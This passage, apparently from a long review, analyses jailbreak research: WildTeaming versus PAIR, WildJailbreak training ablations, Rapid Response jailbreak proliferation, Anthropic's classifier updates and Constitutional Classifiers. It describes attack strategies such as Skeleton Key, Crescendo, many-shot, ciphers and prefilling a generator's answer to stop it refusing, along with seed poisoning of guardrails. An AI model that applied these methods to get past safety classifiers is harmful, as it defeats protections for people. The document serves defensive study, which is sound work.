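PAIR is a useful comparison because it doesn't draw on the mined tactics. It revises each attack using the target's reply and a judge's verdict. The developers gave PAIR the same generator as WildTeaming. They also used a better method than HarmBench's to pick PAIR's strongest attack, which raised its scores well above those HarmBench had published.

PAIR's instructions also explicitly mention one human tactic, which is to supply the opening of the desired reply. To keep the comparison even, WildTeaming's developers put this tactic into every WildTeaming attack and drew three others at random. The table gives the results on 159 HarmBench requests, with WildTeaming's figure first and PAIR's second.

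| Target | ASR | Similarity, same request | Similarity, all requests | Tactic clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 93.1% / 94.3% | 0.722 / 0.790 | 0.527 / 0.530 | 55 / 27 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.0% / 95.6% | 0.722 / 0.792 | 0.527 / 0.537 | 52 / 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.5% / 88.7% | 0.733 / 0.798 | 0.526 / 0.530 | 50 / 26 |
| GPT-4 | 79.9% / 78.6% | 0.731 / 0.802 | 0.530 / 0.538 | 39 / 29 |

WildTeaming's attacks on the same request are clearly more diverse than PAIR's. Across all requests, however, the two methods have nearly equal diversity, probably because the embeddings mostly reflect differences between the requests.

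The difference on the same request may have little to do with whether people devised the tactics. PAIR revises its earlier attempts, so its successive attacks resemble one another, while WildTeaming draws new tactics each time. One could test this by giving Mixtral random draws from a list of tactics that a model had invented. Human-devised and model-proposed methods nearly tied in *AutoRedTeamer*, which suggests that such a list might do almost as well, but the developers didn't try it.

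The multiple-attack score, on which WildTeaming led by nearly 29 points on Vicuna-7B, may also exaggerate the difference. Its similarity cutoff of 0.75 falls between the two methods' average similarities of 0.722 and 0.790, so a different cutoff could produce a smaller gap. The gap also depends on the target model, and was only 4.6 points on GPT-3.5.

The number of tactic clusters is the most direct evidence that seeding adds variety, and WildTeaming produces the most clusters on every target. Even a perfect generator could have used only a small part of the full list of 5,688 clusters, because 159 requests with three random tactics each allow only 477 draws, counting one attack per request. WildTeaming's 55 clusters on Vicuna-7B therefore don't show that the generator lost 99% of the list.

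The two numbers probably aren't counts of the same thing either. The paper defines the smaller one as the total number of unique tactic clusters identified, but its appendix doesn't explain how the developers identified them. The mining procedure found 162 clusters in 400 PAIR prompts, so a random 150 of those prompts should contain at least 61. PAIR succeeded on about 150 requests against Vicuna-7B, yet the table lists only 27 clusters for it. Unless the successful attacks were far more uniform than the 400 prompts, the developers must have counted tactics more coarsely for the table. The ratio of 55 to 27 is still informative if they treated both methods alike, but neither number shows what share of the mined tactics survived.

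### Removing the fixed tactic

Every WildTeaming attack in this comparison contained the same fixed tactic, so some of the method's success could have come from that tactic rather than from the mined ones. To check, the developers repeated the 41-request test with four random tactics and without the fixed one. The attack success rate fell from 95.1% to 92.7%, a difference of one request, and the average number of tries rose from 2.46 to 3.42. The multiple-attack score fell from 86.8% to 80.5%. PAIR scored 56.1% on that measure, so WildTeaming kept about four-fifths of its lead.

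The appendix reports the same test with different numbers of tactics. In the table below, the number of tactics per attack includes the fixed tactic, if there is one.

| Tactics per attack | Multiple-attack score, all random | Multiple-attack score, one fixed | Clusters, all random | Clusters, one fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.6% | 78.5% | 32 | 21 |
| 3 | 77.1% | 83.4% | 35 | 23 |
| 4 | 80.5% | 86.8% | 38 | 31 |
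| 5 | 78.0% | 82.4% | 38 | 30 |
| 6 | 79.0% | 86.3% | 42 | 33 |

In every row, fixing the tactic raised the multiple-attack score and lowered the number of tactic clusters. A reliable tactic helps more attacks succeed, and the wording around it varies enough for them to count as distinct, but it takes the place of another tactic. A developer who chose by the multiple-attack score would therefore pick the version with fewer tactics. The fully random version looks better for training data, which should cover many tactics, and the recipe for WildTeaming's own training set mentions no fixed tactic.

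## WildJailbreak: training a model on the combined tactics

WildTeaming used its pipeline to build WildJailbreak, a public dataset of about 262,000 prompts with answers, and trained a small model on most of it. The model refused almost every attack from the same pipeline and most of the jailbreaks written by people. WildTeaming also retrained the model with parts of the data left out, and those runs show more about what the model had learned than the main results do.

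### The four parts of the dataset

GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests in 13 categories of risk, such as fraud and private information. The developers gave it five hand-collected examples per category, 65 in total. Software then removed near-duplicates, and a classifier removed harmless requests. GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals, with instructions to warn the user and suggest a legitimate alternative.

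Another 50,050 plain requests are harmless but resemble harmful ones. Some contain alarming words, as in a question about exterminating household pests, and others are about sensitive subjects. GPT-4 wrote these too, and GPT-3.5 answered them.

Each of the 82,728 adversarial harmful prompts wraps a plain harmful request in two to seven mined tactics. For each one, the developers reused the refusal that GPT-3.5 had written for the plain request. In the bookshop, the chatbot would learn to answer the scene about the two librarians exactly as it answers a customer who asks outright who the murderer is. Reusing the refusals was a sensible precaution, because versions of GPT-3.5 themselves gave harmful answers to between 44% and 61% of the dataset's test attacks.

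The last part is 78,706 adversarial benign prompts, which wrap the harmless requests in the same kinds of tactics. Here the developers used their low-risk filter in reverse, keeping only the prompts it classified as harmless. GPT-3.5 then answered them directly.

People therefore wrote almost none of the dataset's text and mainly contributed the tactics. The adversarial harmful prompts are also more repetitive than the plain harmful ones. Only 12% of their two-word sequences are distinct, compared with 24% for the plain prompts. However, longer prompts inevitably repeat more, and the developers didn't compute the same figure for the users' original jailbreaks.

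### Training and results

The developers trained Meta's Llama 2 7B on 500,000 examples. Of these, 300,000 came from Tulu2Mix, a collection of general instructions and answers, and 200,000 came from WildJailbreak, with 50,000 from each of its four parts. They first deleted the refusals in Tulu2Mix because some of those answers refused at first and then complied.

A model trained without any refusals is a weak baseline, so the developers also trained one on the original Tulu2Mix. They trained another on Tulu2Mix without refusals plus three existing safety datasets (HH-RLHF, Safe-RLHF and the DAN jailbreaks). The first three columns below give the attack success rate (ASR) on plain HarmBench requests, on WildJailbreak's test of 2,000 attacks, and on 300 prompts that combine human-written DAN templates with HarmBench requests. The last column gives the share of 250 adversarial benign prompts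 that each model wrongly refused.

| Training data | HarmBench | Own test | DAN | Benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data, no refusals | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Original Tulu2Mix | 20.8% | 60.4% | 49.7% | 1.6% |
| No refusals, plus existing safety data | 66.0% | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| No refusals, plus WildJailbreak | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

The improvement is large even compared with the original Tulu2Mix. On the dataset's own test, the trained model also did far better than four versions of GPT-4, which gave harmful answers to 30% to 39% of the attacks. A 13-billion-parameter version of the trained model did slightly better, at 1.5% on the same test and 10.7% on DAN.

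The safety training had small side effects. The 7B model refused four of the 250 adversarial benign prompts, compared with two for the model trained without refusals. On XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming wording, refusals rose from 8.4% to 8.8%, though this test was somewhat easy because the developers had modelled their plain benign prompts on its categories. Scores for general knowledge and conversation held steady or rose, but scores on a set of hard reasoning tasks and a test of truthfulness each fell by 2.6 points.

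### From 1.7% to 14.0%

The obvious explanation for the gap between the two jailbreak tests is that the model learned the generators' versions of human attacks better than the attacks themselves. The tests were about equally hard for the model without refusals, which failed on 71.0% of the synthetic attacks and 66.0% of the human ones. Training on WildJailbreak cut successful attacks by 98% on the synthetic test and 79% on the human one. Sampling error on 300 prompts is about four points either way, or somewhat more because templates recur, which is too small to explain the gap.

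But the tests may also differ in what the prompts ask for. Both take their requests from HarmBench, and the synthetic test uses only HarmBench's standard requests. The benchmark also has contextual requests, which come with background text, and copyright requests, which ask the model to reproduce protected works. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* doesn't specify which kinds the DAN test uses.

This matters because the trained model handled the other kinds less well even without a jailbreak. It complied with 3.1% of the plain standard requests, 9.9% of the contextual ones and 20.0% of the copyright ones, or 9.1% overall. If the DAN test samples all three kinds, a model that treated every jailbreak like the plain request inside it would still score about 9%, so most of the 14.0% would not be due to the human wording.

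The attacks differed in other ways too. The synthetic test draws one to five tactics per prompt, whereas GPT-4 counted an average of 6.6 in the DAN jailbreaks. But the developers kept only synthetic attacks that had beaten at least one weak model, which made the synthetic test harder.

DAN is also a poor test of new tactics. These templates circulated publicly, and users probably pasted some of them into the chatbots whose logs supplied the seeds. The developers also used DAN prompts to train their low-risk filter. Because of similar overlap, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, had to remove benchmark prompts that also appeared in a later training set containing WildJailbreak. The 14.0% probably measures the failure rate on familiar tactics in their original wording. Attacks that used unfamiliar tactics would presumably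 succeed more often.

The developers also trained a model on general data plus the DAN jailbreaks alone. Its ASR was 27.3% on the DAN test, nearly twice that of the model trained on WildJailbreak, and 68.3% on the synthetic test, barely below the 71.0% of the model without refusals. Training on synthetic attacks thus helped greatly against human ones, with little benefit in the other direction.

This is the closest the developers came to testing raw human attacks as training data, but it wasn't a fair test. The DAN collection is probably far smaller than 200,000 examples, since the developers mined only 666 prompts from it, and training on it didn't teach the model to refuse plain requests, 53.5% of which still succeeded. The result still suggests that a large number of rewritten attacks, combined with good refusals and plain examples, can be more useful than a small number of original ones.

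### Which parts do the work

The developers repeated the training with different parts of WildJailbreak. The columns are the same as before.

| Parts of WildJailbreak used | HarmBench | Own test | DAN | Benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Vanilla, harmful and benign | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Vanilla, harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 2.0% |
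| Adversarial, harmful and benign | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| All harmful, no benign | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

Plain examples alone gave little protection against jailbreaks. The model trained on them refused nearly every direct request but still failed on 43.7% of the DAN prompts. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar weakness in reasoning models whose safety training used only plain malicious requests. These models resisted several other kinds of attack much better than before but were less robust against WildJailbreak's attacks, so the paper recommends adversarial training examples.

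The model trained on adversarial harmful prompts failed to refuse 44.3% of the human-written DAN attacks, about as many as the model trained on plain examples. Adding adversarial benign prompts to the training data lowered the failure rate to 16.0%, even though those examples teach the model to comply.

The likely reason is that the generators' attacks have a recognisable style. If every training prompt in that style is harmful, the model can score perfectly by refusing the style without considering what the prompt asks for. Its results fit this explanation well. It refused 99% of the synthetic attacks and more than half of the harmless prompts written in the same style, yet it complied with nearly a third of plain harmful requests. Human jailbreaks lack the style and often succeeded. The bookshop's chatbot would make the same mistake if every librarian in its training data were trying to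 find out who the murderer was. It would learn to refuse prompts about librarians, but would still give the answer to a customer who wrote about museum guards. Adding harmless scenes about librarians to the training data would force it to consider the question being asked.

The developers' other experiments count against the alternative explanation that the benign prompts simply added more data. A model trained on 50,000 adversarial examples, split between harmful and benign, failed on only 9.0% of the DAN prompts. It was trained on about 25,000 harmful examples, presumably half as many as the model that failed on 44.3%, although it also had half as much general data.

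Small differences in these tables may be noise. Chang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same safety examples in different orders, and the order alone shifted average jailbreak results by about two points (one standard deviation). The difference between 14.0% and 16.0% could easily be chance, but the drop from 44.3% to 16.0% is too large to be.

The developers didn't train any model on adversarial prompts that the generators wrote without human tactics, so the results don't isolate the value of the human seeds. The results show that a model needs adversarial examples as well as plain ones, but not that people had to devise the tactics. The developers already had PAIR but didn't build a training set from its attacks.

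### How much data

To measure the effect of size, the developers halved the general data to 150,000 examples and added up to 60,000 from WildJailbreak.

| WildJailbreak examples | Own test, all parts | DAN, all parts | DAN, adversarial only | DAN, vanilla only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 74.7% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 2,000 | 9.5% | 33.7% | 42.0% | 57.7% |
| 10,000 | 6.0% | 24.7% | 26.3% | 53.0% |
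| 20,000 | 4.6% | 23.0% | 25.0% | 56.0% |
| 40,000 | 4.5% | 12.3% | 10.3% | 41.7% |
| 60,000 | 2.3% | 14.3% | 10.7% | 46.3% |

The model needed few examples to learn to resist the pipeline's own attacks. After training on 2,000 examples, of which only about 500 were adversarial and harmful, its failure rate on these attacks fell from 72.5% to 9.5%. The attacks are therefore less varied than one would expect from thousands of tactic clusters.

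The failure rate on the human jailbreaks in DAN fell more slowly. It was still 23.0% with 20,000 examples, then levelled off at 12% to 14% from 40,000. The larger experiment, with 200,000 WildJailbreak examples and twice the general data, also ended at 14.0%. Generating more examples from the same tactics apparently would have helped little on this test. The remaining attacks may have required training examples that the generators didn't write, or the model may have complied with some of the requests anyway.

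### Later models and guardrails

Ai2 released the trained models with the dataset, and then used WildJailbreak in larger projects. The best documented is Tülu 3, Ai2's public recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. Chang and colleagues count 866,138 examples in the recipe's first training stage, including 49,965 from WildJailbreak. Another 50,000 safety examples come from WildGuardMix, the training data for Ai2's guardrail, and 10,835 from CoCoNot, a dataset about when to decline a request. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the safety data as largely independent of the other skills in the mix. It also reports that contrasting benign prompts helped prevent over-refusal, in line with the earlier ablations.

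OLMo 2 1B, a small Ai2 model, follows this recipe, but WildJailbreak makes up only about 6% of its mix, compared with 40% in the original experiment, and the model is much less robust. After the first stage, it failed to refuse 25% of a large set of jailbreaks, according to an automatic judge. That rate rose to 39% after training on preferences between answers and to 43% in the final model. The judge misses many refusals, so the true rates are probably lower, but the increase suggests that later training can undo part of what the model learned from the safety data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found a similar decline after preference training on Dolci, the data for Ai2's later Olmo 3 models. It also found examples in that data that train models to comply with unsafe requests.

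WildGuard, the guardrail released alongside WildJailbreak, has a closely related training set called WildGuardMix. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, describes the set as a mix of synthetic prompts, both adversarial and plain, and real conversations. Some of the conversations come from WildChat, which also supplied seeds for WildJailbreak. WildJailbreak's test may therefore be unusually similar to the training data of a guardrail trained on WildGuardMix.

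*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tried to measure this advantage by testing its detector on 412 WildJailbreak prompts, selected because they shared little wording with WildGuardMix and used attack strategies that the researchers judged absent from it. The detector's score fell from 98.4 to 95.7, and the researchers concluded that familiarity gave only a modest advantage. But Google's guardrail ShieldGemma-2 also lost 2.7 points. Unless ShieldGemma-2 had trained on the same data, the selected prompts may simply be harder, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about familiarity.

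WildJailbreak's test has also become a common benchmark, though researchers disagree about what it measures. *ReSI* (2026), which trains on the dataset, treats the test as in-distribution (similar to the training data) and uses other attack sets as harder tests. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses 250 of the same test prompts as an out-of-distribution check. Both labels can be right, but the second holds only if WildJailbreak was absent from all of a model's earlier training, which is increasingly hard to know. A high score on the harmful prompts can also mean little by itself. In one comparison in *Olmo 3* (2025), the model that did best on them, with 99.6%, scored only 5.7% on the benign prompts.

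Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) used the dataset itself as a source of seeds. They extracted 912 strategies from it and applied each to 125 harmful requests, producing 114,000 new prompts. They call the strategies "in-the-wild", but models had already described the users' tactics and rewritten them into new prompts before this second extraction, so it could not recover any tactic lost in the first round.

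### Replacing the safety data

Another experiment by Chang and colleagues comes closest to a later test of WildJailbreak's value. Working with 1-billion-parameter models, they replaced all 110,800 of Tülu 3's safety examples with the same number from other public sources, mainly NVIDIA's safety data and PKU-SafeRLHF. Both versions had the same number of refusals of harmful prompts. The test combined 2,000 attacks from WildJailbreak with 1,212 human jailbreaks from HarmBench, built from 91 templates.

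After the replacement, the average rate at which the models failed to refuse fell from 49% to 25%, even though most of the test prompts came from the dataset the researchers had removed. They had expected the models to become more vulnerable. The result is surprising because existing safety data did much worse than WildJailbreak in the 2024 experiment. WildJailbreak's developers had blamed the answers in those older datasets, which were only the better of two candidates and could still be poor. The replacement data in the new experiment contained no harmful answers.

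The result doesn't isolate the effect of WildJailbreak, because the swap also removed WildGuardMix and CoCoNot. The models were small, and the average combines synthetic and human attacks. A model can also lower its score by refusing more requests of every kind. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to assume that prompts built from mined tactics are necessary for good results on jailbreaks.

The researchers also compared which prompts succeeded against different models by correlating the models' failure rates prompt by prompt. Models with the same pretraining but different safety data correlated at 0.82 on the human jailbreaks and only 0.39 on WildJailbreak's attacks. Models with the same safety data but separate pretraining runs correlated at 0.77 on the human jailbreaks and 0.85 on WildJailbreak's attacks. Changing the safety data therefore greatly altered which synthetic attacks worked,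 but it had less effect on which human jailbreaks worked than repeating the pretraining did.

One would expect that pattern if Tülu 3's safety data mostly taught the models about attacks in WildJailbreak's style. The pattern isn't conclusive, because a correlation doesn't reflect the overall success rate. If one dataset halved the success rate of every human jailbreak, the correlation would still be perfect.

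HarmBench dates from 2024, so its human jailbreaks can't show how well a model trained on WildJailbreak resists newer ones. A later test could use Fortress, a set of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts that *Self-ReSET* already uses for evaluation.

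## Rapid Response: many variants from one observed attack

WildJailbreak's developers started with thousands of jailbreaks, but a company that finds a new jailbreak in its traffic may have only one example and want to block similar attacks within days. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for this situation. The researchers, from Anthropic, New York University and the training programme MATS, noted that people had publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release. They therefore assumed that some new attacks would succeed, and studied how well a developer could block the rest after seeing a few.

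### One example, a thousand variants

The method, which the researchers call jailbreak proliferation, needs a successful jailbreak and a list of other harmful requests. The generator, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, receives the jailbreak and one of the requests. It summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then writes a new prompt that applies the same strategy and structure to the new request. If the example is a conversation, the generator writes a conversation too. The researchers write the opening of the generator's answer because its safety training might otherwise lead it to refuse. They make 1,000 attempts per strategy, spread evenly over the requests.

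Rainbow Teaming and PAIR search for attacks by trying each prompt on a target and using the result to decide what to write next. Proliferation aims to stay close to one attack that has already worked. It involves no search, and the generator never receives a target's reply. Peng and colleagues compare proliferation to data augmentation, the older practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies, such as rotated photographs for an image classifier.

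Two features of the design should help the variants keep what was new in the seed. Each variant is one rewrite away from the original, so losses don't compound as they did in the toy model. The generator is also given the whole jailbreak, whereas WildTeaming's generator worked mainly from a short description. If the librarians' quarrel has to escalate before one of them names the murderer, the generator's input at least includes the escalation.

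### The benchmark

The researchers tested the idea with RapidResponseBench, which they built from six published attack strategies. The ordinary form of each strategy supplies the seeds and the in-distribution test. Each strategy also has an altered form, used only in a second test, to simulate attackers who adjust a known method after a developer blocks it.

| Strategy | Ordinary form | Altered form |
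|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A model revises a prompt until it works | Disguises some of the words |
| ReNeLLM | Places the request inside a hand-written scenario | Uses another kind of scenario |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to relax its rules | Adds a second instruction |
| Many-shot | Shows the model many examples of compliance | Shows more examples |
| Crescendo | A model steers a conversation towards the request | Encodes the user's messages |
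| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses another code |

The seeds and the two tests come from three non-overlapping sets of 100 requests in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. A defence therefore can't pass by recognising a request from its training data.

The target models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind Llama Guard 2, a guardrail that screens prompts. An attack succeeded if it got past the guardrail and drew an answer from the target model that another model judged harmful. The researchers also measured how often each system refused inoffensive queries from WildChat.

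They compared five ways of using the variants:

- Guard Fine-tuning trains the guardrail on the attacks and an equal number of benign queries.
- Regex has Claude 3.5 Sonnet write text patterns that match the attacks but no known benign query. The system blocks any prompt that fits one of the patterns.
- Embedding fits a simple classifier to the prompts' embeddings.
- Guard Few-shot leaves the guardrail's weights unchanged and shows it the five stored attacks most similar to the incoming prompt.
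- Defense Prompt adds a short reminder to the user's prompt. Claude revises the reminder until the known attack fails and a benign prompt still gets an answer.

Fine-tuning the guardrail worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) more than 240-fold on the ordinary attacks and more than 15-fold on the altered ones. Regex also cut the ASR more than 15-fold on ordinary attacks but did much worse on the altered ones, presumably because a pattern that matches particular strings fails when the strings change.

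Every method increased refusals of benign queries, but fine-tuning did so only minimally. The researchers acknowledge that the small increase is partly an artefact. The guardrail's benign training data and the benign test queries both came from WildChat, so the guardrail could learn what WildChat queries look like.

The benign data also contain no counterpart to WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts. A guardrail trained on a thousand encoded harmful requests and no encoded harmless ones can do well by blocking every encoded request. This blocks few harmless requests, since few people encode innocent questions. The same shortcut would block more of them for PAIR, because its attacks can take the form of a film plot and plenty of users ask for help with film plots. The WildChat test would reveal these errors only if it happened to include enough requests about film plots.

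### Repeating the seed

To check whether the variants helped only by giving the guardrail more training on attacks, the researchers trained it on the observed examples alone, repeated until the dataset was as large as the one with 1,000 variants per strategy. The attack success rate, averaged over ordinary and altered attacks, was about 12% with the repeated examples and about 1.3% with the variants.

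This is good evidence that the variants add something beyond the seed. Both guardrails started from the same observed attacks and trained on the same amount of data, so neither the seeds nor the number of training steps can explain the ninefold difference. WildTeaming reports no comparison this closely matched.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of what the seeds achieved without variants. Suppose that the ordinary and altered attacks had the same ASR, $a$, before any training, and count equally in the average. The two reductions then leave

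$$\frac{0.004a+0.064a}{2}=0.034a,$$

and setting this equal to 1.3% gives an $a$ of about 38%. On those assumptions, training on the repeated seeds stopped about two-thirds of the successful attacks, and the variants stopped about nine-tenths of the remainder. Nearly all the attacks that still worked, 16 of every 17, would be altered ones.

The control doesn't separate the effect of the variants' new wording from the effect of their many different requests, since each repeated seed contains only one request. If the bookshop's staff trained a guardrail on a thousand copies of the librarian prompt, it might learn to block the title of one novel. Software could fill in 999 other titles without rewriting the rest of the prompt, and that variety might be enough. For Cipher, a short program could encode any number of requests exactly as the seed did. Training a guardrail on such copies would show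 whether the generator's rewriting helps beyond varying the requests, but the researchers didn't do this.

They also didn't have the generator write jailbreaks without a seed. A model asked for jailbreaks would probably produce role-plays like PAIR's anyway, so a PAIR seed may contribute little, but the model seems much less likely to come up with a particular code on its own.

### When the generator softens the request

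Peng and colleagues print several variants and note that many others were unfaithful to the seed or the request. In one of their two examples of failure, the generator used the code correctly, but the decoded text was a question about keeping access to a network secure, when the assigned request was about breaking in. In the other, the generator kept the seed's instruction to relax the rules but replaced a weapon with a device for warning people in an emergency.

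In both cases the variants kept the tactic but not the harmful request. This is also regression to the generator, though one might have expected it in the tactic rather than the request. The generator's safety training is probably the cause. Even one of the variants that the researchers present as faithful is about a different subject from the one they assigned.

The guardrail's training set held roughly 1,000 attack examples per strategy, so it must have included nearly every attempt, even the failed ones. Labelling an encoded question about network security as an attack teaches the guardrail to block any prompt in that encoding. Such mistakes can lower the measured ASR, because they push the guardrail further towards judging a prompt by its form rather than its content. Filtering out softened requests might therefore make the guardrail more precise but slightly worsen its score on this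 benchmark.

### More variants or a better generator

Increasing the number of variants improved the fine-tuned guardrail a great deal and the other defences less. The attack success rate (ASR) against Regex and Embedding fell by roughly half with 1,000 variants per strategy. With only the repeated seeds, Defense Prompt beat both the fine-tuned guardrail and Regex, but it improved so little with variants that it ended up behind them.

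The researchers tried generators from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters and ranked them by their scores on a test of general knowledge. The fine-tuned guardrail's ASR was about 40% lower with the strongest generator than with the weakest, though it didn't fall at every step. The other defences hardly benefited from stronger generators. *Rapid Response* calls the gain modest in one place and substantial in another. A 40% cut would take an ASR of 2% down to 1.2%, which is useful but small compared with the fall from 12% to 1.3%.

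General knowledge may be the wrong measure of a generator. The researchers suggest that the variety of its output, its similarity to the model that wrote the original attack and how readily it writes jailbreaks could all matter. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the procedure with newer models, but GPT and Claude refused to write the variants, so it used Google's Gemini, whose safety filters developers can adjust. A company that trains its own models could presumably use a version without refusals.

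In their unmodified version of the procedure, Huang and colleagues made about three variants from each seed and trained Llama Guard 4 on 3,000 variants and 3,000 benign queries. The guardrail wrongly flagged 0.8% to 3.2% of prompts in four benign test sets. One of these was the safe part of XSTest. Its alarming wording makes it a harder test than ordinary traffic, but its questions don't use jailbreak tactics. Their main result is that amplification also multiplies the influence of sabotaged seeds, and that corrupting 1% of the training data could make the guardrail fail badly.

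### How much of the benchmark is human

People invented the six strategies, but programs, not chatbot users, produced all the seed attacks. A language model writes PAIR's prompts and Crescendo's entire conversations. ReNeLLM's scenarios are hand-written, and software modifies the request inside them.

This probably makes proliferation look more faithful than it would be with human seeds. When a model wrote the seed, another model can rewrite it in its usual style and still stay close to the original. A jailbreak by an imaginative person may depend on odd phrasing or a badly organised story, which a generator would tend to tidy up. The benchmark can't detect that loss because its test attacks come from the same programs as its seeds.

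The altered attacks aren't very new either. The researchers chose the alterations themselves, and each is a small change to an existing strategy. Some of the changes occur elsewhere in the training data. PAIR's altered form disguises words in ways that ReNeLLM's ordinary form already uses, and Crescendo's adds encoding, which Cipher also uses. In the terms used earlier, these attacks have new wording or a new combination of tactics. Every test uses a strategy that the guardrail was given at least one example of, so the 15-fold reduction is evidence only about modified attacks. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the system responds might design attacks around it.

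### Anthropic's test on human attacks

Anthropic adopted the method in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections to keep it from helping with weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists proliferation as one way to retrain the classifiers that guard the model after someone finds a jailbreak. It also cites research by Peng and colleagues as an important reason to believe jailbreaks can be fixed quickly.

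A companion document, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), describes a test on attacks by people. The company took about 16,000 prompts from red-teamers who had tried to defeat an earlier classifier and split them in half by date. Training on variants of the earlier half reduced the ASR on the later half from 11% to 0.53%.

This is a better test than the benchmark because people wrote the attacks, and the test attacks came later than the seeds, as they would in practice. But the first half contains about 8,000 prompts, so the result is weak evidence about learning from a single example. Anthropic also split the data by date, not by author, so a red-teamer who found a promising approach in the first half may have kept using it in the second. The later attacks may therefore be mostly familiar tactics in new words. In Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker project, a small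 share of the workers had written most of the attacks.

Anthropic doesn't report results for a classifier trained on the red-teamers' original prompts from the first half, either used once or repeated to match the size of the synthetic set. With thousands of human attacks available, training on those prompts alone could have produced much of the 20-fold reduction. The benchmark's ninefold gain from variants doesn't rule this out, because it compared variants with a handful of texts repeated about a thousand times each.

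The retraining raised false positives from 17.9% to 21.5% on biology questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. Anthropic attributes the rise to more blocking of general biology and expects that more examples of harmless advanced biology would reduce it. Those examples would serve the same purpose as WildJailbreak's benign prompts.

### Speed and repeated updates

Anthropic took 30 to 40 minutes to make a new classifier and another hour or two to evaluate it, but deploying it could take days. A quick repair is useful only if the harm builds up slowly. If a customer of the bookshop gets the murderer's name once, the novel is spoiled, and improving the guardrail later won't help. Anthropic argues that building a weapon would require dozens of queries over weeks or months, so blocking a jailbreak after a few days would interrupt the work. It expects a highly effective, publicly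 known jailbreak that works across the whole domain to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

That estimate also depends on finding the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a monitor can recognise harmful answers after the model has given them. As with WildTeaming's moderation tool, an attack that the monitor misses never becomes a seed. Anthropic has other sources, including a bug bounty and firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, but an attack that the monitor misses and the attacker tells nobody about would still go undetected.

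A deployed guardrail needs many updates, and each could erase something it learned from the last. RapidResponseBench doesn't test this, because the guardrail learns all the strategies in a single round of training. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes updating a guardrail on ten attacks in sequence, without resetting it, and reports that the guardrail retained what it had learned about earlier attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production system that starts a round of updating whenever it confirms a new kind of jailbreak or harmful request, and follows one guardrail through six rounds.

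Some attacks call for more than another round of training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a jailbreak that government red-teamers built to test the company's classifiers. It worked on a wide range of requests and encoded the conversation in a way that the classifiers missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of patching the one example. Generating variants worked against Cipher, a simpler kind of encoding in the benchmark, so the method can handle some encoded attacks. But a classifier that can't interpret the encoded conversation may gain little from a thousand more examples in the same form.

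Anthropic made its most prominent repair in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government imposed export controls on the model on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier and the government had lifted the controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic made the training data, so the repair can't be credited to proliferation. It also gives no success rate for altered versions of the technique.

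## Constitutional Classifiers: known techniques added to rule-based data

Proliferation repairs a classifier after someone finds a jailbreak, but the classifier first has to learn what to block. Anthropic's researchers had tried training language models directly on successful red-team attacks, though the training didn't carry over reliably to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that are separate from the language model. Written rules determine what their training examples are about, and known jailbreak techniques supply much of the examples' form.

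The researchers mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on nearly every question in a domain, because someone building a weapon would need many correct answers. An input classifier checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier checks the model's answer as it is generated. The output classifier doesn't use the prompt, and it can stop an answer partway.

### Rules for the content, techniques for the form

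The rules form a constitution, a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or producing restricted chemicals, among other things. Its longer list of harmless topics includes school chemistry, cooking and the ingredients of cleaning products. The bookshop's harmful list might contain "revealing the murderer", and its harmless list "describing the setting" and "recommending a similar novel".

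The researchers then used a helpful-only version of Claude, which was not trained to refuse, to write questions in every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. This should avoid most of the softening that spoiled some variants in *Rapid Response*, whose generator had ordinary safety training.

The researchers vary the examples by translating or paraphrasing the text, changing the developer's standing instructions, applying known jailbreak techniques, or combining several of these. The meaning stays the same, so each example keeps its label. The prototype's training data included transformed harmless examples as well as harmful ones, much like WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts.

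Regression to the generator affects some of these transformations more than others. A model imitating the style of a jailbreak may fall back on its own habits, which can't happen when software applies a cipher. Sharma and colleagues withhold some details for security, so it is unknown how many of the transformations rely on a model and how many on software.

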